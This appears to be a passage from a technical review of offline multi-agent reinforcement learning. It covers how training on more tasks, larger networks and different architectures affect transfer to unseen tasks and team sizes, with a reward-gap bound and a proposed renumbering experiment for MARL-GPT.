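Hidaoui and colleagues found that training on several tasks instead of one raised scores on unseen tasks by factors of up to 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in SMAX, 2.9 in Connector and 1.3 in foraging, averaged over three learning methods. Adding tasks also adds recordings, so they separately increased the number of recordings from a fixed set of warehouse tasks. Scores on those tasks improved, but scores on unseen tasks levelled off.

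As the number of training tasks grew in the warehouse, the network became somewhat worse at those tasks, but its scores on unseen tasks kept rising. Better general play therefore can't explain the gain on unseen tasks, though it could explain MaskMA's lead over MADT. With the data fixed, enlarging the network from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters also improved scores on both trained and unseen warehouse tasks.

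Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound that fits these results. Let $J_z(\pi)$ be the total reward of policy $\pi$ in task $z$, and $\pi^*_z$ the best policy there. Suppose the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$ in every training task, and moving any policy between two tasks at distance $d$ changes its reward by at most $Ld$. For a new task $z$ at distance $d$ from a training task $i$,

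$$J_z(\pi^*_z) \le J_i(\pi^*_z) + Ld \le J_i(\pi^*_i) + Ld \le J_i(\pi_\theta) + \varepsilon + Ld \le J_z(\pi_\theta) + \varepsilon + 2Ld$$

The trained policy is therefore at most $\varepsilon + 2Ld$ below the best. A larger network can reduce $\varepsilon$, and more varied tasks can reduce $d$, the distance to the nearest training task. The bound is useful only if similar tasks give a policy similar rewards. At the bridge that collapses under six agents, adding a sixth agent changes the reward for "everyone crosses" from 5 to 0, so $L$ would have to be very large.

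Other results suggest that training on more tasks helps. MaskMA's win rate on unseen maps rose with the number of training maps, most sharply between five and eight, though each extra map also added recordings. In MARL-GPT, halving the recordings while keeping all the tasks made little difference in any of five test tasks.

How a network learns can also matter when the data are fixed. HiSSD, ODIS, the adapted UPDeT and transformer imitation all apply attention to entities and used the same recordings, but with expert data their average win rates in larger battles ranged from 14% to 55%, so attention over entities is not enough by itself. HiSSD's common skills helped mainly with transfer. When Liu, Shu and colleagues removed them, HiSSD's win rate with expert data fell from 85% to 81% on the training maps but from 61% to 46% on the unseen ones.

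Among these results, the largest improvement at a new team size came from adding a ten-a-side battle to MARL-GPT's training data. When recordings can cover the target team size, training on a wider range of sizes looks like a more reliable way to improve transfer than changing the architecture. Architecture matters more when recordings of larger teams don't exist. Newer networks for offline learning on many tasks, such as *STAIRS-Former* (2026), still change the attention layers, but none of these studies varies both the architecture and the range of team sizes.

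MARL-GPT would be a good model to test first. In five-agent battles, one could number the units randomly from 1 to 10, instead of always 1 to 5, and renumber the attack actions to match. The model would then train on every number, much as shuffling fills every slot in Hidaoui and colleagues' network. If it then won at ten a side without training on any recordings of that size, the numbering would have caused much of the original failure.
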